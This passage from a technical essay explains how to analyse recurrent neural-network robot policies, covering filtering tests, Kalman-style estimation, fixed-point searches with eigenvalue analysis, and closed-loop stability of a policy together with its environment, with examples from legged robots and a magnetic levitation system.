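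This works because of the hysteresis thresholds. For a weight of 2.42, the formula in the previous section gives an upward jump at an input of 0.94 and a downward jump at −0.74. A sine wave of amplitude 1 is above 0.94 for 11 per cent of each cycle, which is 48 steps at 100 Hz but only 5 steps at 1,000 Hz. The state takes several steps to reach the upper branch, so a fast wave falls again before the jump is complete, and the output only ripples between about −0.6 and −1. A larger self-connection raises the upward threshold, so the wave spends less time above it and the cut-off frequency is lower.

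The same calculation shows that this filter would fail the amplitude check. A wave of amplitude 0.9 never reaches the threshold, so the neuron blocks it at every frequency. A wave of amplitude 2 stays above the threshold long enough to pass even at 1,000 Hz. The 500 Hz cut-off therefore applies only to waves of about the amplitude that Manoonpong and colleagues used. They do describe the filter as nonlinear and note that it distorts the waves it passes. This distortion complicates their high-pass filter, which subtracts the low-pass output from the input. They had to pass the input through another hysteretic neuron so that its shape was similar to the low-pass output, and the output neuron needed its own hysteresis to remove leftover spikes.

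On the hexapod, a version of the filter with a 400 Hz cut-off received the signal from the robot's sound sensors, which also picked up motor noise. The robot kept its slow gait when the sensors detected only its own walking or an 800 Hz tone, and changed to a fast gait when they detected a 300 Hz tone. In the 300 Hz experiment, a second low-pass neuron removed the remaining noise before the signal reached the gait network, so the single neuron wasn't sufficient alone. *Simple Recurrent Neural Filters for Non-Speech Sound Recognition of Reactive Walking Machines*, an earlier abstract by Manoonpong and Woergoetter, describes such a filter running on the robot's own processor and responding to a 400 Hz tone. Both demonstrations are reported without error rates.

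### Testing the cells of a trained network one by one

No one chooses which cells in a trained network filter noise, so finding them requires testing. Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018) made an early attempt in *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) consists of cells that each store a value, with learned gates that control how much enters, stays and leaves. Hasani and colleagues took each cell out of the trained network, kept its input and recurrent weights, and fed it a step and a sine wave. They measured the settling time and total change in output for the step, and the output's amplitude, dominant frequency and correlation with the input for the sine wave.

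Hasani and colleagues applied this to 128-cell networks trained on handwritten digits, share prices, carbon dioxide levels and protein structure. To check whether the measurements predicted a cell's importance, they deleted the cells one at a time and recorded the increase in error. In the digit and carbon dioxide networks, deleting the cells with the strongest responses tended to increase the error most. In the protein network, they expected all the cells to matter about equally, and the error was about the same whichever cell they deleted. The settling times are less clear, because they describe the protein network's cells as the fastest of the four but report the longest average settling time for that network.

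As with the Khepera's connections, deleting a cell doesn't show what the cell did in the network. To test whether it smoothed out noise, an analyst would have to add noise to the input and see whether deleting the cell makes the output noisier.

Testing cells in isolation can also miss the filter. Take two linear cells, each with a self-weight of 0.5 and a weight of 0.4 from the other cell. In isolation, each has a time constant of 1.4 steps. When they are connected, their sum keeps 90% of its value at each step, so the pair has a time constant of 9.5 steps. Testing each cell alone would find two fast cells and no slow filter. Hasani and colleagues acknowledge that simple test inputs can't capture all of an LSTM's dynamics, and none of their tasks involved controlling a robot. Their method is a quick way to pick out cells for further study, but the test for filtering has to include the whole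 network.

### Frequency responses of a levitating machine

Hartmann, Stranghöner and Neumann measured frequency responses on real hardware in *End-to-End Low-Level Neural Control of an Industrial-Grade 6D Magnetic Levitation System* (2025). In their system, a 155-millimetre square plate floats above a tile containing 24 coils and 50 magnetic sensors. The policy is a four-layer GRU (gated recurrent unit) network, a relative of the LSTM, with 256 units per layer. It learned by imitating the manufacturer's controller and sets the coil currents 4,000 times a second.

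Hartmann and colleagues varied the commanded position as a sine wave along one axis at a time, with an amplitude of 0.5 millimetres or 0.5 degrees and frequencies from 0.1 to 25.6 Hz. They compared the manufacturer's controller, the neural policy, and the same policy with an added network that corrects the command for known errors. All three remained stable throughout the tests, and below 1 Hz they followed the command with little lag. At higher frequencies, the manufacturer's controller generally lagged less and amplified the command less, especially in rotation about the vertical axis. The corrected policy did better in a few ranges, such as vertical motion up to 5 Hz.

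These plots relate the commanded position to the plate's estimated position, so they reflect the whole machine, including the coils, the magnets and the plate's inertia. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the neural policy reproduced dips in the gain and phase of the manufacturer's controller along one horizontal axis, although its training contained no sine waves. The policy may have learned the dips by imitation, or the hardware alone could have caused them, since both controllers drove the same machine.

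Differences between the curves are better evidence about the controllers, because the hardware is the same. To isolate the policy, an analyst could feed it recorded observations offline with a small sine wave added to one of them. It would also help to repeat the test on the machine with a weight on the plate, since the weight changes the hardware's response but not the network. This looks feasible, because the policy kept the plate stable with up to 325 grams on it.

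The measurements provide little evidence about noise filtering. At 4,000 steps a second, sensor noise can contain frequencies up to 2,000 Hz, nearly 80 times the highest frequency tested. The sine wave also entered through the commanded position, while the noise enters through the magnetic sensors. Because the test used only one amplitude, the plots can't show whether the response scales with amplitude.

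### Fixed smoothing or estimation

A fixed filter always gives a new reading the same weight. An estimator can do better by taking into account how reliable the reading is. The standard example is the Kalman filter, which keeps an estimate m of some quantity and a variance p that expresses how uncertain the estimate is. Suppose the quantity drifts randomly with variance q per step, and each reading o has an error of variance r. One step of the filter is

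p⁻ = p + q

K = p⁻ / (p⁻ + r)

m(new) = m + K (o − m)

p(new) = (1 − K) p⁻

K is called the Kalman gain. A noisier sensor has a larger r, which makes K smaller, so the estimate moves less towards each reading.

The third line can be rewritten as m(new) = (1 − K) m + K o, which is the smoothing filter with w = 1 − K. If q and r stay constant, K settles at a constant. For r = 90q it settles at 0.1, and the Kalman filter becomes the smoothing filter with w = 0.9 from the start of this section. A frequency response measured under constant noise therefore can't distinguish an estimator from fixed smoothing.

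Changing the sensor noise can help show whether a policy filters like a Kalman filter. If the standard deviation of the noise doubles, r rises to 360q, K falls to 0.051 and the time constant doubles from 9.5 to 19 steps. At each noise level, the analyst can run the policy twice with identical noise, add a small pulse to one reading in one of the runs, and track the difference between the outputs. Averaging over many pairs of runs gives the weight of a single reading and how long its effect lasts. The analyst needs both measurements because saturation can also reduce the weight of a reading. As the noise grows, a tanh neuron spends more time where its curve is flat, so its output responds less to each reading. But its memory gets shorter, whereas a Kalman filter's gets longer.

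This test can provide evidence that a policy filters noise, but it can't rule filtering out. A Kalman filter has to be given r or have another mechanism infer it from the readings, and training at one noise level doesn't require that mechanism. A policy trained this way could be an excellent estimator under its training conditions and still keep the same gain when the noise changes. A second test looks at the first few steps after a restart, when an estimator with no prior information should rely heavily on its readings. With r = 90q, its weights on the first three readings are about 1, 0.50 and 0.34, and later weights fall toward 0.1, whereas a fixed filter uses 0.1 from the beginning.

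Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Representations in State-Space Layers for Deep Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, added the Kalman update to policies built from state-space layers, which update a hidden state by a learned linear rule. The noise variance r was computed from the incoming data. They compared these policies with ordinary recurrent ones. In one task, the agent receives noisy numbers and must decide whether their true mean is above or below zero. Before deciding, it can request another number at a penalty to its reward. The noise level varied between episodes, and some tests used noisier numbers than any in training. The agents with Kalman layers requested more numbers when the noise was higher and earned more reward than any other agent with memory, including those with a GRU or a transformer.

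Luis and colleagues also added noise to the observations in nine simulated control tasks. Kalman layers significantly improved on plain state-space layers overall, while the GRU and the transformer did barely better in some tasks than a policy with no memory. In six tasks with increasing noise, however, the plain state-space policy coped best with a simulated walker, and the transformer coped best in two others. These scores suggest that a GRU doesn't easily learn the filtering built into the Kalman layer. This evidence is indirect because Luis and colleagues compared rewards without measuring how much weight the GRU gave to each reading.

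Theory from 2026 shows that simpler networks can in principle hold an estimate. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) constructs a linear filter for an environment that moves between hidden states in a fixed order. The filter exactly reproduces the logits of the state probabilities (the scores from which a softmax computes them). Finding a fixed linear recurrence in a policy therefore doesn't prove that it only smooths, since such a recurrence can also be an estimator. Leeftink and colleagues show that, for linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, a recurrent policy can carry the Kalman estimate multiplied by a matrix that reflects the costs. In that case, an analyst should look for a linear mixture of the estimated quantities in the hidden state, because there may be no single neuron that holds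 any of them. Both results concern what a network can represent, and a trained policy may have learned something else.

*Recursive KalmanNet* (2025) comes closer to the test itself, although it studies a recurrent network that is designed around a Kalman filter and only estimates, without acting. When the measurement noise differed from that in training, the network remained nearly as accurate as the optimal Kalman filter. Its gains, which set the weight on new readings, also adjusted to changes of noise regime that were absent from training. However, its estimates of its own uncertainty did not always match its actual errors. An analyst should therefore check a policy's gains and uncertainty estimates separately, because the gains may adapt correctly even if no part of the hidden state accurately measures uncertainty.

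### Smoothing that the network doesn't do

The smoothness of a motor signal may come entirely from outside the network. In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies*, Xu and Tran (2026) trained a network with no memory to swing a pendulum upright by moving the cart that carries it. In the laboratory, their first version drove the motor voltage from −6.5 to +9.1 volts within 0.02 seconds, and the cart's plastic wheel broke in about two seconds. They then added a hand-written filter to the policy's output, both in training and on the hardware. This is the same smoothing filter with w = 0.967, a step of 0.01 seconds and a time constant of about 0.3 seconds. Its half-power frequency is about 0.53 Hz, and it would cut the variance of white noise to 1.7 per cent of its original value. Recording the voltage before and after the filter shows how much of the smoothing the network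 does. Bypassing the filter on the robot is a worse test here, because the policy was trained with it and may depend on it.

Saturation can also look like filtering. Lu and Liu (2020), in *A2*, studied a GRU policy that holds an underwater platform in place against disturbances stronger than its thrusters. They reduced the network to a finite-state machine and found six states that nearly all the test runs visited. Five correspond to full thrust in all three directions, and the sixth is the starting state. If a policy commands 3 newtons from a thruster that can supply 2, noise of half a newton in the command doesn't change the thrust. A slow change of half a newton doesn't either, whereas a low-pass filter would let it through. The analyst should therefore test at an operating point away from the limits, or record the command before the limit applies.

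The robot's body smooths its movements too. When a sinusoidal force acts on a free mass, the amplitude of the motion falls with the square of the frequency. A peak force of 2 newtons moves a 1-kilogram mass about 5 centimetres either way at 1 Hz, but only half a millimetre at 10 Hz. A robot can therefore move smoothly while its policy sends commands with large, rapid fluctuations, as long as these don't damage the motors. A rhythm that the policy and the body generate together can also suppress noise, as a later section explains. To locate the filter, an analyst needs simultaneous recordings of the raw sensor, the network's input, the network's output, the motor command and the movement. The filtering happens between the two successive points where the gain for fast signals drops relative to the gain for slow ones.

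## Finding fixed points and reading the dynamics around them

A frequency response describes a policy near one operating point. It doesn't show how many states the policy could settle in under the same observation, or what separates them. For one or two neurons, an analyst can work out both with algebra. For a recurrent layer with 256 state variables, the analyst has to find the fixed points numerically, usually with Sussillo and Barak's method.

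Simulation alone finds only some fixed points. If the analyst holds the observation constant and runs the policy, the state typically moves to an attractor. Running the update rule backwards, where possible, leads to points that repel the state in every direction. Neither method finds saddles, because the state moves away from a saddle along some direction whether the rule runs forwards or backwards. Saddles matter because they lie on the boundaries between attractors and so help determine which attractor the state reaches.

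### The search step by step

Sussillo and Barak turned the search into a minimisation problem. For a policy that updates in discrete steps, the quantity to minimise is

q(h) = ½ |f(h, o) − h|²

The difference f(h, o) − h is how far the state would move in one step, so q is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else. The analyst then does the following:

1. Choose an observation o and hold it constant.
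2. Run the policy normally, save the hidden states it visits, and pick many of them at random as starting points.
3. From each starting point, adjust h (not the weights) until q stops falling.
4. Discard the end points where q is still above a chosen tolerance, or list them separately as slow points.
5. Merge end points that are almost identical.
6. Compute the Jacobian ∂f/∂h at each remaining point, and its eigenvalues.
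7. Classify the point as an attractor if every eigenvalue has a magnitude below 1, a repelling point if every magnitude is above 1, and a saddle if there are some of each.

The bistable neuron from earlier, with w = 2 and u = 0, shows how minimising q differs from simulation. Its fixed points are −1.92, 0 and +1.92. Starting from 0.5, simulation takes the state to +1.92, while minimising q leads to 0, where the Jacobian is 2, so the point is repelling.

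Sussillo and Barak searched their three-bit memory network for fixed points, starting from 600 visited states, and found 26. Eight were the attractors that hold the memories, two had four unstable directions, and the remaining 16 were saddles with one unstable direction. To check that the network used the saddles, they repeated one switch between memories with input pulses of increasing size. As the pulses grew, the state passed closer to a saddle until it switched to the other memory.

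### From eigenvalues to time constants

Each eigenvalue λ has its own time constant, given by the earlier formula as

|1/ln|λ||

steps. For λ = 0.98, ln λ is −0.0202 and the time constant is about 49.5 steps, or one second for a robot that takes 50 steps a second. The outer absolute value makes the formula work for unstable directions too. With λ = 1.02, a deviation grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) in roughly 50 steps. The complex pair 0.96 ± 0.20i has a magnitude of 0.98 and also rotates the state, by one full turn about every 31 steps.

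When an eigenvalue λ is near 1, a small error in λ causes a large error in the time constant. For the same robot, an eigenvalue of 0.99 instead of 0.98 doubles the time constant from about one second to two.

*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) measured the memory of text classifiers this way. In an LSTM that classified reviews as positive or negative, the slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of about 100. The reviews averaged 175 words, so only a few directions could carry information from the beginning of a review to its end.

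The eigenvectors show what such a direction stores. Maheswaranathan and colleagues projected each word's immediate effect on the state onto the left eigenvector of the slowest direction, which gives the part of the effect that lasts. Positive and negative words moved the state opposite ways along this direction, and neutral words hardly moved it. In a robot policy, the same calculation would show which sensors affect a long-lasting memory.

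### Choices that change the answer

Each observation a policy receives as input defines a different system with its own fixed points. Sussillo and Barak trained one network to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, each selected by a different constant input. Every input had its own fixed point in the middle of the corresponding oscillation, and that point didn't exist without the input. For the memory network, they set the input to zero because its inputs were brief pulses and they wanted to know what happened between the pulses.

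Zero is often a poor choice of constant input for a robot policy. In the text classifiers, replacing zero with the average word made no difference, but the average word was already almost zero. The simulated quadruped in *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots* (Rush, Heckman and colleagues, 2024) receives three orientation signals, one of which is −1 when the robot is level. The three signals can't all be zero at once, so an all-zero observation describes an impossible posture. Observations recorded at several moments of a normal run are safer, but holding any of them constant still removes the feedback through the robot's body. This can give misleading results, as the next section explains.

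A loose tolerance on q finds places where the state moves slowly as well as true fixed points. With w = 2 and u = 0.54, just past the threshold of 0.533, the bistable neuron has no lower fixed point, but q still has a local minimum of about 0.000026 near x = −0.88. Sussillo and Barak call such a minimum a ghost. A state coming from the lower branch takes about 40 steps to pass it, so it works as a memory in a task that lasts 20 steps. A tolerance of 10⁻⁴ would include this ghost, but the 10⁻⁸ that Maheswaranathan and colleagues used would not.

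Sussillo and Barak trained a network to average its last two input pulses. With a strict tolerance, they found two fixed points. With a looser tolerance of 10⁻⁴, they found a two-dimensional sheet of slow points, on which the network stored the two numbers. The state drifted along the sheet over 1,000 seconds, but a new pulse arrived every 5 to 30 seconds, so the drift hardly mattered.

The tolerance is easier to interpret as a speed. With the formula for q above, a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ lets the state move up to 0.00014 per step, and 10⁻⁴ allows 0.014, which could add up to 0.7 over one second of walking. A small q also doesn't guarantee that a true fixed point is close. Along a direction with eigenvalue λ, the distance to the fixed point is the speed divided by |1 − λ|. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, this is at most 0.0003 for λ = 0.5 but up to 0.14 for λ = 0.999. The end points around a single slow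 attractor can therefore spread out in a line, which an analyst could mistake for a continuous row of attractors.

A search for fixed points can start from states the robot visited or from random states. Starting from visited states tends to find points that matter to the behaviour, but only under the conditions that the analyst recorded. Random states cover more of the space but may lead to points that the robot never approaches. Using both, and labelling each point with the kind of start that led to it, shows which points came only from random starts.

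An LSTM passes two lists of numbers to its next step, the cell state and the gated output, which is usually called the hidden state. Both belong in the state vector h. Suppose a cell keeps 98 per cent of its value at each step and its gates ignore the previous output. Its memory has a time constant of 49.5 steps, but an analyst who differentiates only the new output with respect to the old output would get zero and wrongly conclude that the cell has no memory.

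### Fixed points in a pendulum agent

Huang, Singh and Rajan (*Learning Dynamics and Geometry in Recurrent Neural Controllers*, 2024) tracked fixed points through the training of agents that applied a torque to balance a pendulum upright. Each agent had a recurrent layer of 64 tanh units. Some received only the pendulum's angle, so they had to infer its velocity from memory.

Over 100 training updates, the hidden states of these agents formed a ring that represented the pendulum's angle. A stable fixed point appeared first and moved towards the part of the ring that represents the upright position. An unstable fixed point appeared later, at the part that represents hanging straight down. This is the reverse of the pendulum's physics, in which hanging is stable and upright is unstable.

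Across five training runs, the closer the stable point was to its final position, the closer the agent's reward was to its final level. But both change during training, so some correlation would be likely even if neither affected the other. Huang and colleagues did not move the fixed point in a trained agent to see whether the pendulum then balanced at the wrong angle. They also don't specify which input they held constant during the search for fixed points. The five longest time constants rose early in training and then fell, which they interpret as the agent first gathering a lot of information and later keeping only what the task needs.

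### Navigation agents that never stand still

Xu and Barak (2020), in *Implementing Inductive Bias for Different Navigation Tasks Through Diverse RNN Attr-ractors*, had trouble finding a suitable input to hold constant. Their agent looks for a reward in a square room and sees only the eight cells around it. Its 512-unit network also receives the agent's last action, which is always a move in one of four directions. If any of these moves is held as the input, a network that tracks position should keep updating its estimate and never settle.

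Xu and Barak therefore supplied the average of the four actions as input. They recorded hidden states while the agent moved around, then ran the network from each one with this input. To decide how long to run it, they tested how well the resulting states predicted the agent's position on new paths. Accuracy began to fall at about 25 steps, which they took as a sign that the states were moving on to irrelevant fixed points.

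Some networks were trained to output the agent's position and others to output the last wall it touched. In a typical position network, the states settled onto something like four smooth sheets, one for each wall. In a typical wall network, they settled at four separate points. An untrained network had no slow points. The position networks did better than the wall networks when new obstacles appeared, but worse when the room changed size.

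This makes it plausible that the sheets and points shape what an agent can learn. However, the network never normally receives the average action, and Xu and Barak chose the stopping time because it allowed them to recover position. Forward simulation also can't find saddles. When they repeated the analysis with LSTMs, the results were similar, except that the wall network had slow regions instead of separate points. They suspect that a longer run would have produced the points.

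### The quadruped study

In the ANYmal study by Rush and colleagues, each recurrent policy passed its observations through two ordinary layers, of 512 and 256 units, before the LSTM. During training in a physics simulator, the robot received rewards for matching the commanded velocity and penalties for knee collisions and sudden changes in torque, among other things. The terrain gradually became more difficult, and gravity, friction and sensor noise varied.

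In the versions trained with pushes, a push had a 1 per cent chance of starting at each time step and, once started, a 2 per cent chance of ending at each step. Pushes lasted a second on average, and their force was at most 0.23 times body weight along each axis. The test pushes were much stronger but lasted only 0.1 or 0.2 seconds. Rush and colleagues tried 17 forces on 100 robots for each policy. The policy whose training passed errors back through 16 steps recovered reliably from sideways forces of up to 3.5 times body weight in one direction and 3 times in the other. For the 4-step policy, the limits were 2.5 and 1.5.

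The fixed-point search started from random states and included the cell state. The robust 16-step policy had two attractors and one saddle, whose single unstable direction pointed towards the attractors. The state spiralled as it approached the attractors. The fragile 4-step policy had two attractors, four saddles and one marginally stable point, meaning one with an eigenvalue magnitude close to 1. Its attractors were farther than the robust policy's from the centre of the loop that the state follows during walking.

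Rush and colleagues then displaced the hidden state while the robot walked at 2 metres per second. They chose the displacements using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which recorded states vary most. Displacing the state along its direction of motion shifted the timing of the gait, while displacing it across that direction had almost no effect. Displacements along the dominant components had larger effects than others, and the state returned to its usual pattern within half a gait cycle. Rush and colleagues see this as evidence of structured, low-dimensional dynamics like those found in primates.

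These results are expected from an attracting limit cycle. A displacement off the loop decays, but a displacement along it remains as a change of timing because nothing restores the position along the loop. Rush, Jayaram and Humbert (2023), in *From Data-Fitting to Discovery*, had already pushed a similar robot and seen its recurrent state return to the loop within one or two gait cycles, though they show this for only one robot. Neither experiment depends on how many fixed points lie inside the loop.

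In the ANYmal study, the fragile robots kept walking when Rush and colleagues set the recurrent state to zero. The abstract doesn't give the number of trials, how long the state stayed at zero, or what the robust robots did, so it isn't clear that the fragile policy relies more on its current sensor readings than the robust one does.

### Do more fixed points make a policy fragile?

Rush and colleagues say the fragile policy steps in place when told to stand because it has extra fixed points, but they searched for fixed points in only one network of each kind. Even if fixed points had nothing to do with robustness, the fragile network would have more of them about half the time. Training ten networks of each kind from different random starting weights would be a much better test.

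The length of the training window offers another explanation. Sixteen steps last 320 milliseconds, long enough to cover a whole 100-millisecond push, while four steps last only 80 milliseconds. Rush and colleagues suspect that the longer window helped the network work out accelerations. That could make the robot more robust whatever its fixed points are.

The search also doesn't match the standing test. The sensor readings in that test were all zero, but the LSTM still received a nonzero input because the two layers before it add constant bias terms. Rush and colleagues acknowledge this and say that without the biases they would expect both policies to settle at an attractor. This suggests that they searched with zero input to the LSTM, in which case the seven fixed points belong to a different system from the one that stepped in place. An analyst could instead feed zeros into the first layer,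 record what reaches the LSTM and repeat the search with that input.

Even the corrected list might not explain the stepping. If the readings stayed at zero, the network received no information about the legs, and a lasting rhythm would have to come from the network's own dynamics. The most likely source is a limit cycle, which a fixed-point search doesn't detect. Running the LSTM alone on the recorded input would show whether it oscillates.

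I think the study is good evidence that the two networks differ internally and that the search works on a robot policy of this size. It's weak evidence that the number of fixed points affects balance.

### Later work on robot policies

Rush and colleagues (2024) trained four policies for the same robot, with and without difficult terrain and random pushes, and measured how often each recovered. At a sideways force of three times body weight, the policy trained with both recovered 76.1 per cent of the time, compared with 21.0 per cent for the one trained on terrain alone. To find which neurons mattered, they fixed selected neurons at their average value over a gait cycle while pushing the robot. This disturbs the network less than setting them to zero, because it holds the neurons near the centre of their usual loop. They also traced the recovery to a quick sideways step from the hip.

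Leeftink and colleagues instead pushed the hidden state towards the gradient of the estimated value during training. They did this with policies for locomotion tasks that included two humanoid robots, the H1 and the Berkeley humanoid. The trained hidden states contained information about that gradient that a linear readout of the environment's state could not provide. This result concerns what the hidden state represents, and a fixed-point search could complement it by showing how long the information lasts.

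### What a search can miss

No finite number of starting points guarantees a complete list of fixed points. If 0.5 per cent of starting states lead to a particular fixed point, 600 random starts will miss it about 5 per cent of the time, rising to 55 per cent if only 0.1 per cent of states lead there. A simple check is to repeat the search with new starting states. If new points keep appearing, the list is incomplete. Networks with piecewise-linear units allow exact searches, which a later section covers.

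The Lefschetz fixed-point theorem provides another check when the state can't grow without limit, as in a tanh network or an LSTM with constant input. Across the full set of fixed points, the number with an even count of real eigenvalues greater than 1, minus the number with an odd count, must be exactly 1, provided that no eigenvalue equals 1. The bistable neuron satisfies this with two attractors and one repelling point, and the robust quadruped policy does with two attractors and one saddle.

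The 26 points in the three-bit memory network fail this check. That network runs in continuous time, where the equivalent count is the number of unstable directions. The eight attractors and the two points with four unstable directions have even counts, so each adds 1. The 16 saddles have odd counts, so each subtracts 1. The total is −6 instead of +1, so at least seven fixed points must be missing. The missing points may well have several unstable directions and no role in the switches that Sussillo and Barak explained. An incomplete list can also pass, because a missing attractor and a missing saddle with an odd count cancel out.

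A search can also find fixed points that have little to do with the behaviour because the network's state never gets near them, but a distant point can still be relevant. In the sine-wave network, the state stayed far from the fixed points, yet their eigenvalues predicted all 51 frequencies well. Sussillo and Barak checked that the linear approximation was still reasonable at that distance. An analyst can do the same for a robot policy by using the Jacobian at the nearest fixed point to predict each recorded state from the one before it, then comparing the predictions with the recorded states.

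The hardest mechanisms to find are those that operate while the state is still on its way somewhere. Take two variables that follow

x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + 2 y(t)

y(t+1) = 0.9 y(t)

Both eigenvalues are 0.9, which suggests that any deviation fades with a time constant of 9.5 steps. But if y starts at 1 and x at 0, x climbs to about 7.7 over the first nine steps before it decays. A policy could use this temporary growth to recover quickly from a push, and the fixed points and eigenvalues alone would not reveal it.

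An analyst can also measure stability by following the moving state, which doesn't require a fixed point. Li and colleagues ran pairs of nearly identical simulations for 1,000 steps and averaged the logarithm of the factor by which the gap between them changed at each step. An average of −0.02 corresponds to an eigenvalue of about 0.98. This method works on a limit cycle as well as near a fixed point, but a long average hides short bursts of growth in the gap. In the two-variable example, the average would be about −0.1 despite the burst, so the analyst should also plot the gap over time.

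## Analysing the policy and its environment as one system

A fixed-point search holds the observation constant, so the policy's actions no longer affect what it senses. On a working robot, an action moves the body, the movement changes the next observation, and the observation changes the hidden state. The policy and environment therefore form a closed loop. This loop can be unstable even when the policy by itself is stable, and the reverse can also happen.

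Two variables are enough to show this. Let s be a robot's distance from its target, positive on one side and negative on the other, and let the action u change it directly. The policy keeps one number, h, the running total of every distance it has sensed:

s(t+1) = s(t) + u(t)

h(t+1) = h(t) + s(t)

u(t) = −0.5 s(t) − 0.1 h(t)

If an analyst disconnects the policy from its environment and holds s constant, h behaves like the one-variable map of the first section with w = 1, so its eigenvalue is 1. If s is zero, h keeps its value forever, which looks like a permanent memory. If s is positive, h grows without limit.

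On the robot, neither of these things happens. Substituting the action into the equation for s gives the joint system:

s(t+1) = 0.5 s(t) − 0.1 h(t)

h(t+1) = s(t) + h(t)

Its eigenvalues satisfy λ² − 1.5λ + 0.6 = 0, so they are 0.75 ± 0.19i. Their magnitude is √0.6, or 0.77, so a deviation fades with a time constant of about 4 steps. If the robot starts on target with h = 1, h falls to 0.09 in eight steps. The stored value pushes the robot off its target, and the robot then senses the displacement, which cancels the stored value.

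If a steady wind adds d to the distance at every step, the joint system settles at s = 0 and h = 10d, where the action exactly cancels the wind. The running total h therefore still holds information about the wind while the wind blows, and loses it within a few steps after it stops.

If the weight on h in the action rises from 0.1 to 1, the magnitude becomes √1.5, or about 1.22. The robot then swings from side to side, and the swings grow tenfold about every 11 steps. The policy's own update rule hasn't changed, so its eigenvalue is still 1. The table adds two policies that multiply h by 1.1 or 0.5 at each step before adding s.

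| Policy's own eigenvalue | Weight on h in the action | Magnitude in the closed loop | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.77 | Fades, time constant 3.9 steps |
| 1 | 1 | 1.22 | Grows |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.81 | Fades, time constant 4.6 steps |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.12 | Grows |

The policy with an eigenvalue of 1.1 controls the robot well, even though its internal state would grow without limit if it were disconnected from the robot. The policy with an eigenvalue of 0.5 retains almost no information for more than a few steps, but it makes the robot oscillate more and more widely.

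For a policy without memory, *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification* (2025) writes the loop between policy and environment as a single map from one environment state to the next. It also defines a flow map, which takes a starting state to the state a fixed number of steps later. With a recurrent policy, the state must also include the policy's hidden state and the values stored in any hand-written filters.

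In a simulator, an analyst can measure the joint Jacobian without writing any equations. The analyst saves the complete state, changes one variable slightly, runs one simulation step, and records how much every variable differs from an unchanged run. For a walking robot, a full gait cycle is a better interval than one simulation step, because the Jacobian changes as the legs move. Foot contacts can make the measurement unreliable, because a small change can alter when a foot lands. If halving the change doesn't halve the differences, the linear approximation has failed.

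### Stability during training

*Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments* (Ger and Barak, 2025) tracks the joint eigenvalues through training. A network of 100 neurons pushes a mass along a line and must bring it to rest at a target. The network senses only the mass's position, so it must infer the velocity from memory. For a linear version of the network, the paper combines the position, the velocity and the 100 hidden variables into one vector, which a single matrix updates at each step.

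The network first learned to push against the displacement, which made the joint system of network and environment unstable while the recurrent weights were still negligible. An analyst who looked only at those weights would see almost no memory and no instability. The dominant eigenvalues of the joint system are 1 ± √σ, where σ is the overlap between the network's input and output weights. Pushing against the displacement makes σ negative, so the eigenvalues have magnitude √(1 + |σ|), which is always above 1. With σ = −0.05, an oscillation grows about 3.4-fold over a 50-step training episode.

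Progress then stalled until the network had learned to infer velocity, which brought the joint eigenvalues below 1. After this, the movements became fast and stopped oscillating. Ger and Barak explain the stall as a conflict between controlling the mass over the next few steps and keeping the loop stable in the long run. As their theory predicted, training with shorter episodes moved the dominant eigenvalue away from stability, and training with longer ones moved it towards stability.

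Ger and Barak also trained an identical network, with the same starting weights, to imitate one that had finished training. The imitator received white noise instead of positions, and its outputs did not move the mass. During training, they periodically connected it to the mass to test it. Its control error rose to a sharp peak before falling, but its imitation error had no such peak. Over all of training, the imitation error fell roughly tenfold and the control error about ten-thousandfold. A half-trained imitator can therefore get worse at controlling the mass even as its outputs get closer to its teacher's.

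The two networks finished with similar policies, but Ger and Barak judged this by fitting a rule with only two numbers, one for the response to position and one for the response to velocity. It is also less certain why the networks took different routes. The imitator may have learned differently because it lacked feedback, or because it trained on white noise, which does not resemble the path of a moving mass. Training the imitator on recorded paths would separate these explanations. A second task, in which networks steered a cursor along a path made of several sine waves, showed the same contrast. The network with feedback learned the slow waves before the fast ones, in distinct steps, and the imitator's control error again peaked before it fell.

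An auditor can't conclude from a low prediction error on logged data that a policy is safe to connect to a robot.

### A rhythm shared by a wheel and its neurons

The examples so far have a single resting point. A loop can also have several attractors, or a rhythm, when the network by itself has neither. Sándor, Nowak and colleagues (2018), in *Kick control*, demonstrated this with a Lego robot that has two driven wheels. They designed the control by hand, so nothing in it is learned. The robot's only sensors measure the angle φ of each wheel, and each wheel has two neurons of its own:

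τ dx₁/dt = cos φ − x₁

τ dx₂/dt = sin φ − x₂

Each neuron is a smoothing filter in continuous time, usually with a time constant τ of 250 milliseconds. The neurons have no connections to themselves or to each other. If someone holds the wheel still, the neurons settle at cos φ and sin φ from any starting values.

The motor command imitates the rods of a steam locomotive. Each neuron's output sets a target position, and a simulated spring pulls the wheel towards it. When the wheel turns, the neurons lag behind its angle, and this lag produces a torque in the direction of rotation. At a steady rotation speed ω, the torque is approximately

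(ak/2) · ωτ / (1 + ω²τ²)

where k is the stiffness of the simulated spring and a is the steepness of the neurons' output curve. Friction opposes the rotation with a torque fω. If akτ is greater than 2f, the two balance at

ω = ±√((akτ − 2f) / (2fτ²))

so the wheel can roll steadily forwards or backwards. Each direction is a limit cycle of the wheel and the neurons together, and the starting conditions determine which one the wheel follows.

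The stiffness k plays the same role as the weight on h in the two-variable example. It determines what the robot does, even though it doesn't appear in the neurons' equations. In simulations by Sándor and colleagues, the wheel came to rest at k = 1.4, rocked back and forth at k = 1.65 and rolled at k = 1.85.

When the robot drove straight into a wall, it reversed and drove away, although it had no distance or contact sensor. Sándor and colleagues explain that contact with the wall temporarily destroys the forward limit cycle, and the state moves to the backward one. The forward cycle exists again after the robot pulls away, but by then the robot is following the backward cycle. They describe the reversal as robust. However, their equations don't include a wall, so this explanation rests on the recorded motor torques. The rebound may also have helped to turn the wheels.

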